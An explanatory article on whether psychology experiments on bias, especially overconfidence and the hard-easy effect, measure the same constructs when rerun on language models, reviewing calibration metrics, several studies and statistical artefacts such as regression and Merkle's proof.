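# Construct validity when judgment and decision-making experiments are rerun on language models

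## From a human experiment to a claim about a model

Psychologists who study judgment and decision-making use short, standard tasks that produce systematic errors in people, such as overconfidence in their answers or estimates that shift toward an irrelevant number. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given many of these tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have often concluded that the models share the human biases. Whether that conclusion follows depends on construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of some unobserved property.

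Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) give a typical general-knowledge question: which city has more inhabitants, Hyderabad or Islamabad? A participant picks a city and then gives her stated confidence, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). One answer isn't enough to judge that confidence, since she may be 90% sure and unlucky. Over many questions, though, 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence should be right. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) put the typical figure at about 75%, and report that people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were certain.

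In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of task to 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered six sets of questions, from science trivia to law-school logic puzzles. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct, which gives an overconfidence score of nine percentage points. The abstract describes the models as "like people, too sure they are right". The score is uncontroversial, but "like people" is ambiguous. It can mean that the models' score has the same sign as people's, or that models and people have the same failing.

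### What the experiment does with people

Many judgment experiments compare two or more versions of a task, called conditions, that differ in one respect. The researcher randomly assigns participants to conditions, so the groups differ on average only in the version they saw. If the groups' average answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the version caused the difference.

Anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on an estimate, illustrates the design. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a pair of texts. In the control version, a marketing manager has to choose what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The treatment version is identical except that it first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. If two groups of people each read one version, the experiment would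 yield an effect, which is a measured difference in responses, whatever inside the respondents produced it.

That effect is a difference between groups. Each participant sees only one version, so the psychologist cannot tell which participants the number influenced, or by how much. The confidence task has a simpler design, often with a single condition, but its main result is also an average over many people and questions.

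An experiment on a model has no people to assign to different versions of a text. Malberg and colleagues instead sent each version to the model in a separate call, and repeated this five times for each of 200 management scenarios, for each of 30 biases. They found evidence of all 30 biases in at least some of the 20 models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier. Another model, GPT-4o, helped write the scenarios. Even if their average shift equaled the one from a classic human experiment, the two would measure different things, because theirs is taken across many texts given to one model, and the human one across many people given one text or a few.

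### What a language model is

Developers first train a language model, which is a neural network, on text from across the internet to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. *Language models and psychological sciences* (2023) describes the result as a statistical model of the relationships between words and phrases in the training data. At this stage the network only continues text. Developers then tune it to behave as an assistant, commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shifts its output toward answers that human raters preferred.

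A model produces an answer by computing a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how varied the picks are, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window, the limited span of text it can process when it answers, which includes the question and any instructions. An earlier conversation affects the answer only if the software puts it, or a summary of it, into that window.

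In the confidence task, the model therefore produces "90%" the same way it produces "Hyderabad", by continuing the text so far. The number may still be a good indication of whether the answer is right. It may also partly reflect how confidently people write, what raters liked, or published accounts of the same experiment.

### How the practice began

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) proposed treating OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, "as a participant in a psychological experiment". They argued that ordinary performance tests show only what a model can do, while psychologists had spent decades designing tasks that separate different ways of reaching an answer. They started with 12 famous vignettes, including the Linda problem, in which people tend to judge that a politically active woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller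 than a bank teller. GPT-3 made the same mistake. It answered six of the 12 vignettes correctly, and Binz and Schulz found that all 12 answers could be described as human-like.

The second figure is weaker evidence of human-like reasoning than it seems, because an answer counted as human-like if it was either correct or a common human error. A flawless reasoner would also have scored 12 out of 12. On Wason's card task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, GPT-3 gave the accepted answer, and this counted as human-like even though most people miss it.

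Binz and Schulz doubted their vignette results because GPT-3 had quite possibly been trained on these vignettes, and small changes to them changed its answers. For example, it chose wrongly when Wason's cards were listed in a different order. In a preprint of the paper, Binz and Schulz (2022) asked whether GPT-3 could pass as a human in a psychology experiment and, on the vignettes alone, answered "No". They then tested it on newly generated tasks and on pairs of gambles on which people show six known biases. GPT-3 showed three of the six, including a preference for sure outcomes and sensitivity to whether a choice was framed in terms of gains or losses. Unlike people, it did not switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses.

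The method spread faster than doubts about it. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) write in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases* that the earlier paper on GPT-3 "propelled the adoption of psychological frameworks" for testing language models. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so its particular answers are mostly of historical interest.

### Construct validity

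Psychologists faced the problem of inferring a property from a test score long before there were language models to test. A committee of the American Psychological Association coined the term "construct validity" in the early 1950s, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained what it involves in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

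Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without further interpretation. A psychologist who says that it measures proneness to anxiety is making a further claim, because it might equally measure academic ambition. More results can decide between the two. Suppose the scores also correlate .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety explains this pattern, but ambition does not. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of relations around a construct its nomological network, and held that this network gives the construct its meaning. They described even a construct that has passed every test so far as "at best adopted".

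Later writers sort the evidence into kinds, four of which matter most here. Content evidence shows that the items fairly sample the test's domain. For an overconfidence test, this means showing that nobody picked the questions for being tricky. Criterion evidence shows that scores correlate with an outside measure of interest, such as how often a person loses bets she felt sure of. Convergent evidence shows that different measures of the same construct agree, for example that people who are overconfident about trivia are also overconfident when they forecast. Discriminant evidence shows that the measure is distinct from measures of other things, and that a high overconfidence score reflects more than ignorance or a liking for round, high numbers.

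*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) established the importance of discriminant evidence. It treats every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores reflect both the trait and the method used to measure it. In its reanalysis of 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, which could suggest a single trait of good character. But classmates' ratings of honesty correlated only .12 with honesty scores from a word-association test. Most of what the ratings had in common came from the raters. If a battery of bias tests gives a model only short written problems with numbered options, its scores may likewise correlate because of the shared format.

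Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of what a score means, and that the score depends on who responds and in what setting as well as on the items. Whether that meaning carries over from one population to another therefore has to be checked each time, which is the point most relevant to models. Messick also described how a score can be too high for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a musician taking a sight-reading test already knows the piece.

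People who build tests for language models often give no evidence that the tests measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for scoring models) from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and even a remark that the tasks resembled real programming work could count. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Few of these benchmarks rerun psychology experiments, so the figures describe language model testing more broadly. A familiar remedy is to check how scores on different benchmarks relate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of several benchmarks that all claim to measure mathematical reasoning.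 Models' scores on them should agree with one another, and more closely than they agree with scores for other abilities.

### The inference in four steps

The route from a rerun experiment to a shared bias can be set out as follows.

1. Researchers gave the model the same task that psychologists gave to people.
2. The same effect appeared.
3. The effect reflects the same construct in the model as in people.
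4. The model and people therefore have comparable traits, a trait being a stable disposition that shows itself across tasks, wordings and occasions.

Calling the task the same assumes that its wording gives the person and the model the same problem. Often even the format differs. Michael and colleagues put a worked example in the prompt, asked for output in a fixed data format, had the models reason step by step on most question sets, and collected a probability for every option on multiple-choice items. The participant with the two cities picks one and gives one number. These choices are sensible for a model, but they mean that the comparison changes the format as well as the respondent. The text may also imply more than the experimenter intended. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia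 that changed only the price of a product, from $5 to $8. Purchases at first rose with the price, and the model's answers were consistent with a world in which competitors' prices and past prices had changed too.

Saying that the same effect appeared assumes that the averages are comparable and that the pattern does not depend on one choice of questions or wording. The nine-point score averages very different results. On science trivia and reading passages, all but one small model were consistently underconfident, while on logic puzzles and on spotting false answers the models tended to be overconfident. With more trivia and fewer puzzles, the average could have shown underconfidence instead. Human averages also depend on the choice of questions, so comparing averages from different question sets is risky.

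The argument depends mostly on the claim about the construct. The evidence that a score measures overconfidence comes from people, and, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out, a human validation study should use a sample that represents the population the test is for. No such sample includes a language model. Lin therefore holds that researchers must argue that a model has a human attribute, not assume it, and adds a causal condition from Borsboom and colleagues that the attribute must exist in the system and changes in it must change the score. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) goes further and calls it a category error to measure human self-discipline in a model at all.

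That last verdict seems too strong for overconfidence. Anxiety and self-discipline arguably presuppose a body or a continuing self, but an overconfidence score requires only stated probabilities and a record of right and wrong answers, so even a weather bureau can have one. Messick allowed for scores that describe groups, institutions and objects, and Cronbach and Meehl noted that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, although they measure the two in entirely different ways. Physicists can apply the same construct to both because a well-tested theory ties the two measurements to the same quantity. Researchers who rerun a human experiment on a model use nearly the same procedure in both cases but have no such theory to connect them.

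They can look for it by checking whether the neighbouring relations hold as well. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025) describes a study in which people and chatbots did the same tasks, including a picture-guessing game. Both groups had similar success rates and overestimated beforehand how well they would do. Asked afterwards how they had done, people lowered their estimates and the chatbots did not. The chatbots therefore matched people's initial overestimate but lacked the correction that normally follows it in people. This counts against treating a matching score as enough, at least for chatbots of 2025 and earlier. It does not prove that the initial overestimate had different sources in the two groups, since judging past performance may be a separate skill that those chatbots lacked.

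The final step, to comparable traits, requires more evidence than a two-group experiment provides, even for humans. Such an experiment can show that anchors shift the average estimate without showing that any individual is prone to anchoring and would be again next month on another task. Establishing a trait requires measuring the same individuals repeatedly on several tasks and testing statistically whether the results are consistent. An average from one prompt format provides neither the repeated measurements nor the tests needed to establish a trait in a model.

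### Describing a model and standing in for people

How much of the inference a researcher needs depends on the purpose. Some purposes only require describing the model. For example, a hospital considering whether to rely on a model's "90% sure" needs to know how often such answers are right on the kinds of questions the hospital will ask, with the model and settings it will use. This is criterion evidence, and it requires no comparison with humans. A researcher who also claims that the model has a disposition to be overconfident needs convergent and discriminant evidence from models as well.

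Others want to use the model in place of people, to pilot a survey or predict how the public would respond. For this purpose, the model must be judged against human data, and matching the average is not enough. Lin cites work by Bisbee and colleagues in which ChatGPT reproduced average political attitudes in the United States, but with too little variation between simulated respondents and with some relations between variables reversed. Lin also cites a study by Aher and colleagues in which models reproduced human behaviour in bargaining games and in Milgram's obedience experiment, but not the wisdom of crowds, which depends on different people making different mistakes.

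A model that makes a good adviser can be a poor substitute for human participants. If its stated confidence always matched its accuracy, for example, it would not reproduce the overconfidence of the participants in Koriat and colleagues' summary, who were wrong on a fifth of the answers they called certain.

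## Overconfidence: what a confidence score measures in people and in models

The overconfidence score is the difference between two averages: mean stated confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. Errors in opposite directions cancel in such averages, so researchers often report a second number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and find the gap between mean confidence and the proportion correct in each. Then they ignore the signs of the gaps and average their sizes, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

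ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total.

Suppose a woman answers ten questions. On five of them she says she is guessing (50%), and she gets four right. On the other five she says she is 90% sure, and she gets three right. Her confidence averages 70% and seven of her ten answers are correct, so her overconfidence score is zero. But she is underconfident by 30 points when she says she is guessing and overconfident by 30 points when she says she is 90% sure, so her expected calibration error (ECE) is .30. Michael and colleagues report both measures because the ECE gives the size of the errors but not their direction.

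A second person says 70% every time and gets seven right. Both of his scores are zero, yet his confidence gives no clue about which answers to trust. A third measure, AUROC, detects this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. He scores .50, the same as chance, and the woman scores .38, which is worse than chance. (Ten questions are too few for real use. Five answers at 90% can be 80% or 100% correct but never 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated person would have some ECE.)

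### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that psychologists have called "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than others. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain a true value, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

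The three kinds of overconfidence don't rise and fall together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse.

The most common experiment asks people how confident they are in each answer, but this can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Moore and Healy give the example of a question about whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure of "liqueur" overrates both her performance on that item and the precision of her knowledge. To tell the two apart, it would have to be possible to show one without the other, for instance by being too sure of having done badly. That makes no sense with two options, because being too sure that "precious stone" is wrong means being too sure that "liqueur" is right. Moore and Healy suggest asking people to estimate their score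 on a whole set of questions instead. People who have just rated their confidence in each answer tend to estimate a lower total than those ratings imply.

Most studies of models use the item-by-item question, so their scores mix the two forms too. A researcher could separate them by asking a model how many of its last ten answers were right, or by asking for 90% ranges. Overplacement is harder to measure in models, because the researcher has to decide whether a model's peers are other models or people.

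### Where a model's confidence comes from

An experimenter can measure a person's confidence only by asking, but can measure a model's in at least three ways. The simplest is to ask for a number, which researchers call verbalized confidence. The second is to read the probabilities that the model computes for its next token, if the developer makes them available. On a multiple-choice question, this means the probability of an answer's letter, such as "B", relative to the other letters. For a longer answer, researchers often take the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. In the third, a variant of the second called P(True), researchers show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the word "true".

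The third option is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes such a test for Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 100 trivia questions, with three extra answers per question, so the score can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. The score also depends on temperature, because a setting that makes a model repeat itself produces high agreement whether or not the answer is right.

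Only the confidence number a model states matches what a person does in the experiment. A token probability is how likely the model is to produce a certain text, not how likely the text is to be true. For example, a model may split its probability between "USA" and "United States", giving each a low value even though both are correct. Psychologists have no comparable measure for people. Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree is roughly like asking a person the same question again, but the person will probably remember their earlier answer.

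A model's stated confidence has the same form as a person's, but that doesn't make it the best guide to the model's accuracy. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) cites five earlier studies to show that whether stated numbers or token probabilities work better varies with the model and the task. The paper also counts any output without a readable answer and number as a wrong answer given with full confidence. This rule is prudent when deciding whether to rely on a model, but in a comparison with people it would count formatting mistakes as overconfidence. A psychologist would normally treat a blank response as missing data.

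### Models and people on the same questions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, directly compared the stated confidence of models and people. To get questions that the models had probably not seen in training, they used a program to combine facts from Wikidata, a public database, by logical rules. For example, if one place is in a second and the second is in a third, then the first is in the third. The researchers removed ambiguous relations by hand, and GPT-4o turned the results into 10,000 questions of the form "Is it true that ...?"

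Five models from 2024 or earlier answered the questions at temperature 0. The prompt instructed each model to think step by step, choose yes or no even if unsure, explain its reasoning and list the facts it had used. Each model then had to give the probability that its answer was correct, and separate probabilities that the facts and the reasoning were correct.

For the human comparison, Sun and colleagues picked 2,000 clearly worded questions and recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each person answered ten questions and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. A computer then drew a random chance of winning a bonus. If the draw was below the participant's stated confidence, she won only if her answer was right. Otherwise, she won with the chance drawn. Under this rule, overstating or understating her confidence could only lower her chance of winning.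 The main analysis used 545 of the 588 people who finished, excluding those who reported at least 50% confidence on five or fewer questions. These exclusions raised average human confidence by one or two points, so they did not create the gap with the models.

On these 2,000 questions the results were as follows.

| | Correct | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence score (points) | Standard deviation of confidence (points) |
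|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 | 5.6 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62% | 85% | 24 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 62% | 95% | 33 | 7.5 |

All five models were more overconfident than people, including the models with similar accuracy. Part of the gap comes from people's readiness to say they were guessing. They gave a confidence of exactly 50:50 for nearly 35% of their answers, and about 54% of those answers were right. On the remaining answers, people must have averaged roughly 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, an overconfidence score of eight or nine points. That is still far below GPT-4o's 26, so the 50:50 answers don't explain the whole gap.

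Some features of the study limit what we can conclude from the gap. The models had to write a justification before rating themselves and the people did not, and only the people had money at stake. GPT-3.5's accuracy of 35% is also too low to be explained by ignorance alone, since guessing would get about half of these questions right. Something in the questions, or in the way the model answered them, pushed it toward the wrong option.

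A higher overconfidence score alone doesn't establish the title's claim that models amplify a human bias. If models had absorbed overconfidence from human writing, we might expect them to be confident about the same things as people, but in the study's second experiment the correlation between human and model confidence was only .08. In the same experiment, people who saw a model's answer and could revise their own became 5.6 percentage points more accurate, but their overconfidence rose by 4.2 points. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, it rose by 7.6 points.

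### Is the pattern a Dunning-Kruger effect?

Sun and colleagues also fitted a line relating accuracy to stated confidence. For people, the slope was .52, so when their confidence dropped by ten points, their accuracy dropped by only about five, and they became less overconfident. GPT-4o's slope was 2.65, which means that a ten-point drop in confidence went with a drop of more than 26 points in accuracy, and its overconfidence grew. Sun and colleagues call this difference "a stark manifestation of the Dunning-Kruger effect" and suggest that a model cannot detect gaps in its training data.

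The effect takes its name from a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and David Dunning. Students in the bottom quarter on a reasoning test scored around the 12th percentile but on average placed themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that judging an answer takes the same skills as producing it, so people without those skills can't see their own mistakes. They compared more and less skilled people, whereas the slope compares one model's more and less confident answers. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes the same result as an "inverted" Dunning-Kruger pattern, which suggests that the label does little to clarify the result.

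The slope has a simpler explanation. As Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) note in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, the slope of a fitted line equals the correlation between the two variables multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. The fit statistics that Sun and colleagues report imply a correlation between confidence and correctness of about .22 for people and .30 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's confidence therefore tracked its accuracy slightly better than people's did. Its slope is steep because its numbers hardly varied:

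- People: .22 × 47.4 / 20.3 ≈ .5
- GPT-4o: .30 × 46.5 / 5.6 ≈ 2.5

If GPT-4o had spread its confidence scores as widely as people did, with the same correlation, its slope would have been about .7, and its overconfidence would have shrunk as its confidence fell. Its scores carried usable information but were bunched near the top of the scale, which doesn't require a special failure to detect gaps in its knowledge. A user could correct for the bunching. In the second experiment, which used the three most accurate models, answers with stated confidence above 90% were right nearly 80% of the time, and the rest about half the time.

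GPT-3.5 was the least accurate and the most overconfident model, and o1 was the most accurate and the least overconfident, which resembles the original effect. But all three GPT models stated an average confidence of about 95%. When confidence is the same for every model, the overconfidence score is a constant minus accuracy, so the least accurate model must get the highest score.

Critics have made similar points about people. If a researcher uses the same test to rank people and to calculate their errors, bad luck both lowers a person's rank and inflates her apparent overestimate. Critics also argue that people guess their scores imprecisely and tend toward a common, flattering default, which is furthest from the truth for the least skilled. Magnus and Peresetsky add that a student who usually scores 95 out of 100 has little room to guess too high. Their model, which had random errors and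 limits at both ends of the scale but no difference in self-insight, reproduced the pattern in 665 students' exam predictions almost perfectly.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the psychological explanation for the Dunning-Kruger pattern. They gave 151 people one set of visual puzzles to measure skill and a separate set, with a confidence rating after each puzzle, to measure self-assessment. Weaker performers were less confident than stronger ones and used the information they had just as efficiently. Differences in performance accounted for nearly all of the pattern.

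The dispute about the effect in people is not quite settled. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, had replied to earlier versions of these criticisms some months before. He cited a study that ranked economics students by their previous grades, so that luck on the exam could not distort the ranking, and still found the effect, though it was somewhat smaller. He also cited *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, which supports the idea that low performers respond less to evidence about their own answers.

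Luck has little effect on the models' measured accuracy, because 10,000 questions are enough to measure it precisely. The criticism about a common default fits the models very well. Dunning adds that misjudgments are real whatever causes them, and a stated confidence of "95%" can indeed mislead a user regardless of what produced it. But saying that models and people share the effect implies that it has the same causes in both.

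*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models were most overconfident in the languages where they performed worst, such as COBOL and Prolog, and the weaker models were more overconfident than the stronger ones. Confidence that varies less than accuracy would produce both patterns. The paper leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical, yet its abstract uses the phrase "human-like cognitive biases". The correlations it reports across models and across languages are identical to three decimals, and so are their p-values. Six models could not produce that p-value, so the between-model correlation is best ignored.

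### The same answer with different confidence

A score that measures how sure a model is of an answer should not change much when only the measuring procedure changes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this on all 20 combinations of five open models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, and four sets of questions. They kept each model's answer, its stated confidence and the grading fixed, and read the token probability of that answer after different texts, such as the bare question or the full prompt that had originally produced it.

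After the bare question, the answers had an average token probability of .15, which was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, the average was .73, above accuracy in all 20, so the same models with the same answers went from underconfident to overconfident. The ranking of answers by probability also changed, and average AUROC rose from .57 to .76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of .70, so which measure looked better could depend on which prompt the researcher used when measuring token probabilities. This may help explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. When the models chose from listed options instead of writing free text, the shift was small for four of the five.

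When Kim and Kang had models rate their confidence in supplied answers, the ratings depended more on an answer's form than on whether it was correct. The models rated the standard form of a correct answer 11 points higher on average than another correct form of it, but rated a correct answer less than six points higher than a plausible wrong one.

A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a question with a possible answer, placed in either the model's turn or the user's. Stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's turn, though the difference was only 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. People may well favor their own answers too, but in the usual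 experiment they always rate their own, whereas a researcher testing a model can change the apparent author by moving the answer to the other turn.

### What assistant training changes

Each of the six models in that study has two versions, one trained only to continue text and one further trained as an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Assistant training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and the ECE of the token probabilities by 13 points. The contrast was clearest in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose accuracy barely changed, from 81.4% to 82.1%, while its ECE nearly tripled, from .04 to .11. Putting the questions in chat format made calibration slightly worse still.

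Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite one explanation for assistants' overconfidence: the systems that score answers during training tend to favor confident ones, right or wrong. If so, an assistant's overconfidence score partly measures what its training rewarded. A person whose employer rewards sounding sure might get a similar score without feeling sure.

However, assistant training can't fully explain the calibration error in stated confidence. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each answer option, the ECE averaged .39 before assistant training, about two thirds of the .61 it averaged afterwards in chat format. Models trained only to continue text had fairly well-calibrated token probabilities, but the percentages they stated were poorly calibrated. These ECE figures also cover options that the models would not have chosen, so they are not comparable with a human overconfidence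 score.

Newer models do not necessarily state more useful confidence scores. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on identifying the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. This is one narrow task, and all five older models in Sun and colleagues' study were at least somewhat more accurate when they stated higher confidence. The six newer models differed in average confidence by large and very consistent amounts. Either a stable disposition to be overconfident or a fixed habit of writing high numbers could produce that consistency.

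## The hard-easy effect: why almost every judge shows it

The same person can look overconfident or underconfident depending on how hard the questions are. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of general-knowledge questions when they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident when they got more right. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. By the 1990s many of them treated it as the main finding of research on confidence, and several had built theories to explain it.

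The hard-easy effect may arise because people don't notice when questions get harder, so their confidence stays up while their accuracy falls. But it can also come from the way researchers calculate it. In that case, people and a language model may both show the effect only because researchers applied the same calculation to both.

### How the effect can arise without a bias

Most of the human evidence comes from two-option questions like the one about Hyderabad and Islamabad. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) calls this the half-range method, because participants who pick the answer they think is more likely should never be less than 50% confident in it. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) describes three features of such data that can each produce a hard-easy effect in people with no bias.

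One reason for the hard-easy effect is that the confidence scale runs only from 50% to 100%. A person who gets every question right can't be overconfident, because her confidence can't exceed 100%. If she gets only half of them right, she can't be underconfident, because her confidence can't average less than 50%. If people also make small errors in turning a feeling into a number, those errors can only lower the number for someone who feels certain and raise it for someone who feels she is guessing. Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of these errors from their own laboratory's data and calculated how people with perfect underlying judgment would score. Such people would seem overconfident by six points on a set where they got half the answers right, and underconfident by six points on a set where they got all of them right.

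Luck also contributes to the hard-easy effect, because a lucky guess raises accuracy and lowers the overconfidence score by the same amount. Critics of the Dunning-Kruger studies have raised the same problem. Juslin and colleagues illustrate it with four invented cases, which could be four people or four topics.

| Case | True accuracy | Stated confidence | Luck | Observed accuracy | Overconfidence score |
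|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .75 | .75 | +.05 | .80 | −.05 |
| 2 | .75 | .75 | −.05 | .70 | +.05 |
| 3 | .75 | .75 | +.05 | .80 | −.05 |
| 4 | .75 | .75 | −.05 | .70 | +.05 |

Confidence matches true accuracy in every row, yet observed accuracy and the overconfidence score correlate at −1.00, a perfect hard-easy effect. The score changes sign at .75, where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found the change in people. Five points of luck is not unusual, since chance typically moves the score of a person whose true accuracy is 75% by about six points on a 50-question test. Juslin and colleagues call this problem linear dependency.

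The remaining source is regression toward the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Suppose a researcher sorts 20 topics by how many questions people got right. Some topics will rank at the bottom because people know little about them, others because the usual clues happened to mislead. Confidence on these topics will be low too, but not as low as accuracy. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) drew psychologists' attention to this problem in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*. They showed that people whose true judgments were perfectly calibrated would still produce the usual patterns of misjudgment if they reported those judgments with random error.

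Some regression would remain even if researchers asked an unlimited number of questions, because confidence and accuracy are imperfectly related. Juslin and colleagues accept that this part is more genuine, but they doubt that it reveals a bias in thinking. One popular theory held that people are overconfident because they search their memories for reasons that support their answer. For that theory to explain the whole hard-easy effect, people would have to start searching for reasons against their answer once they got more than 75% right.

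### How much is left in people

The slope of a line relating the overconfidence score to accuracy measures the size of the effect. A slope of zero means no effect, and a slope of −1 means confidence doesn't follow accuracy at all. In 17 data sets from their own laboratory, Juslin and colleagues found a slope of −.63. When they corrected for the ends of the scale, the slope shrank to −.41.

Juslin and colleagues used a method from Klayman and colleagues (1999) to keep a lucky guess from affecting both accuracy and the overconfidence score. They split the questions in each data set into two groups, then measured accuracy on one and overconfidence on the other. This correction alone gave a slope of −.42, and both corrections together gave −.20, which was not statistically different from zero. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from −.47 to +.07, so a moderate effect could remain. Juslin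 and colleagues also warn that each correction rests on assumptions, and that errors can accumulate when the corrections are combined.

The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. People who write quizzes like surprising facts, and Lichtenstein and colleagues warned in 1976 about "deceptive" questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared 95 sets of questions that researchers had picked in the ordinary way with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds of set, but accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones. Overconfidence was nine points for the picked sets but only one for the random sets.

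The picked questions were also harder, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. When Juslin and colleagues compared only hard sets with equal accuracy, about 65%, people were overconfident by ten points on the picked questions and by five on the random ones. A high overconfidence score on a hard set can therefore partly reflect how the writer chose the questions.

### Merkle's proof

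Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, turned these arguments into a proof. Suppose that someone takes many tests. For each test, let d be the proportion of correct answers, f the average confidence, and OC = f − d the overconfidence score. There is a hard-easy effect if OC tends to be low when d is high, which means that their covariance is negative. Substituting f − d for OC gives

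cov(d, OC) = cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. The covariance of two quantities also equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so

cov(d, OC) = sd(d) × [sd(f) × corr(d, f) − sd(d)]

The standard deviation outside the brackets is positive whenever accuracy varies. The sign therefore depends on the brackets, and the hard-easy effect appears exactly when

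sd(f) × corr(d, f) < sd(d)

This condition is easy to meet. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the effect must appear whenever confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. In Juslin and colleagues' review, the standard deviation across sets was four points for confidence and seven or eight for accuracy. If the two varied equally, the effect would still appear unless the correlation were perfect. If a judge's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten points and a correlation of .8 with her confidence, her confidence would need a standard deviation of at least 12.5 points to avoid the effect.

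A judge who pays no attention automatically meets the condition. Merkle gives the example of an undergraduate who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes. His confidence is unrelated to the questions, so the correlation is zero, which makes the left side of the inequality zero.

More surprisingly, a judge who states her confidence perfectly also shows the effect. Suppose she takes three tests of ten questions each, has exactly a 70% chance of being right on every question, and says "70%" every time. She may still get six right on one test, seven on another and eight on the last, which gives her overconfidence scores of +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. The test with the lowest score looks like the hard one, and she looks overconfident on it.

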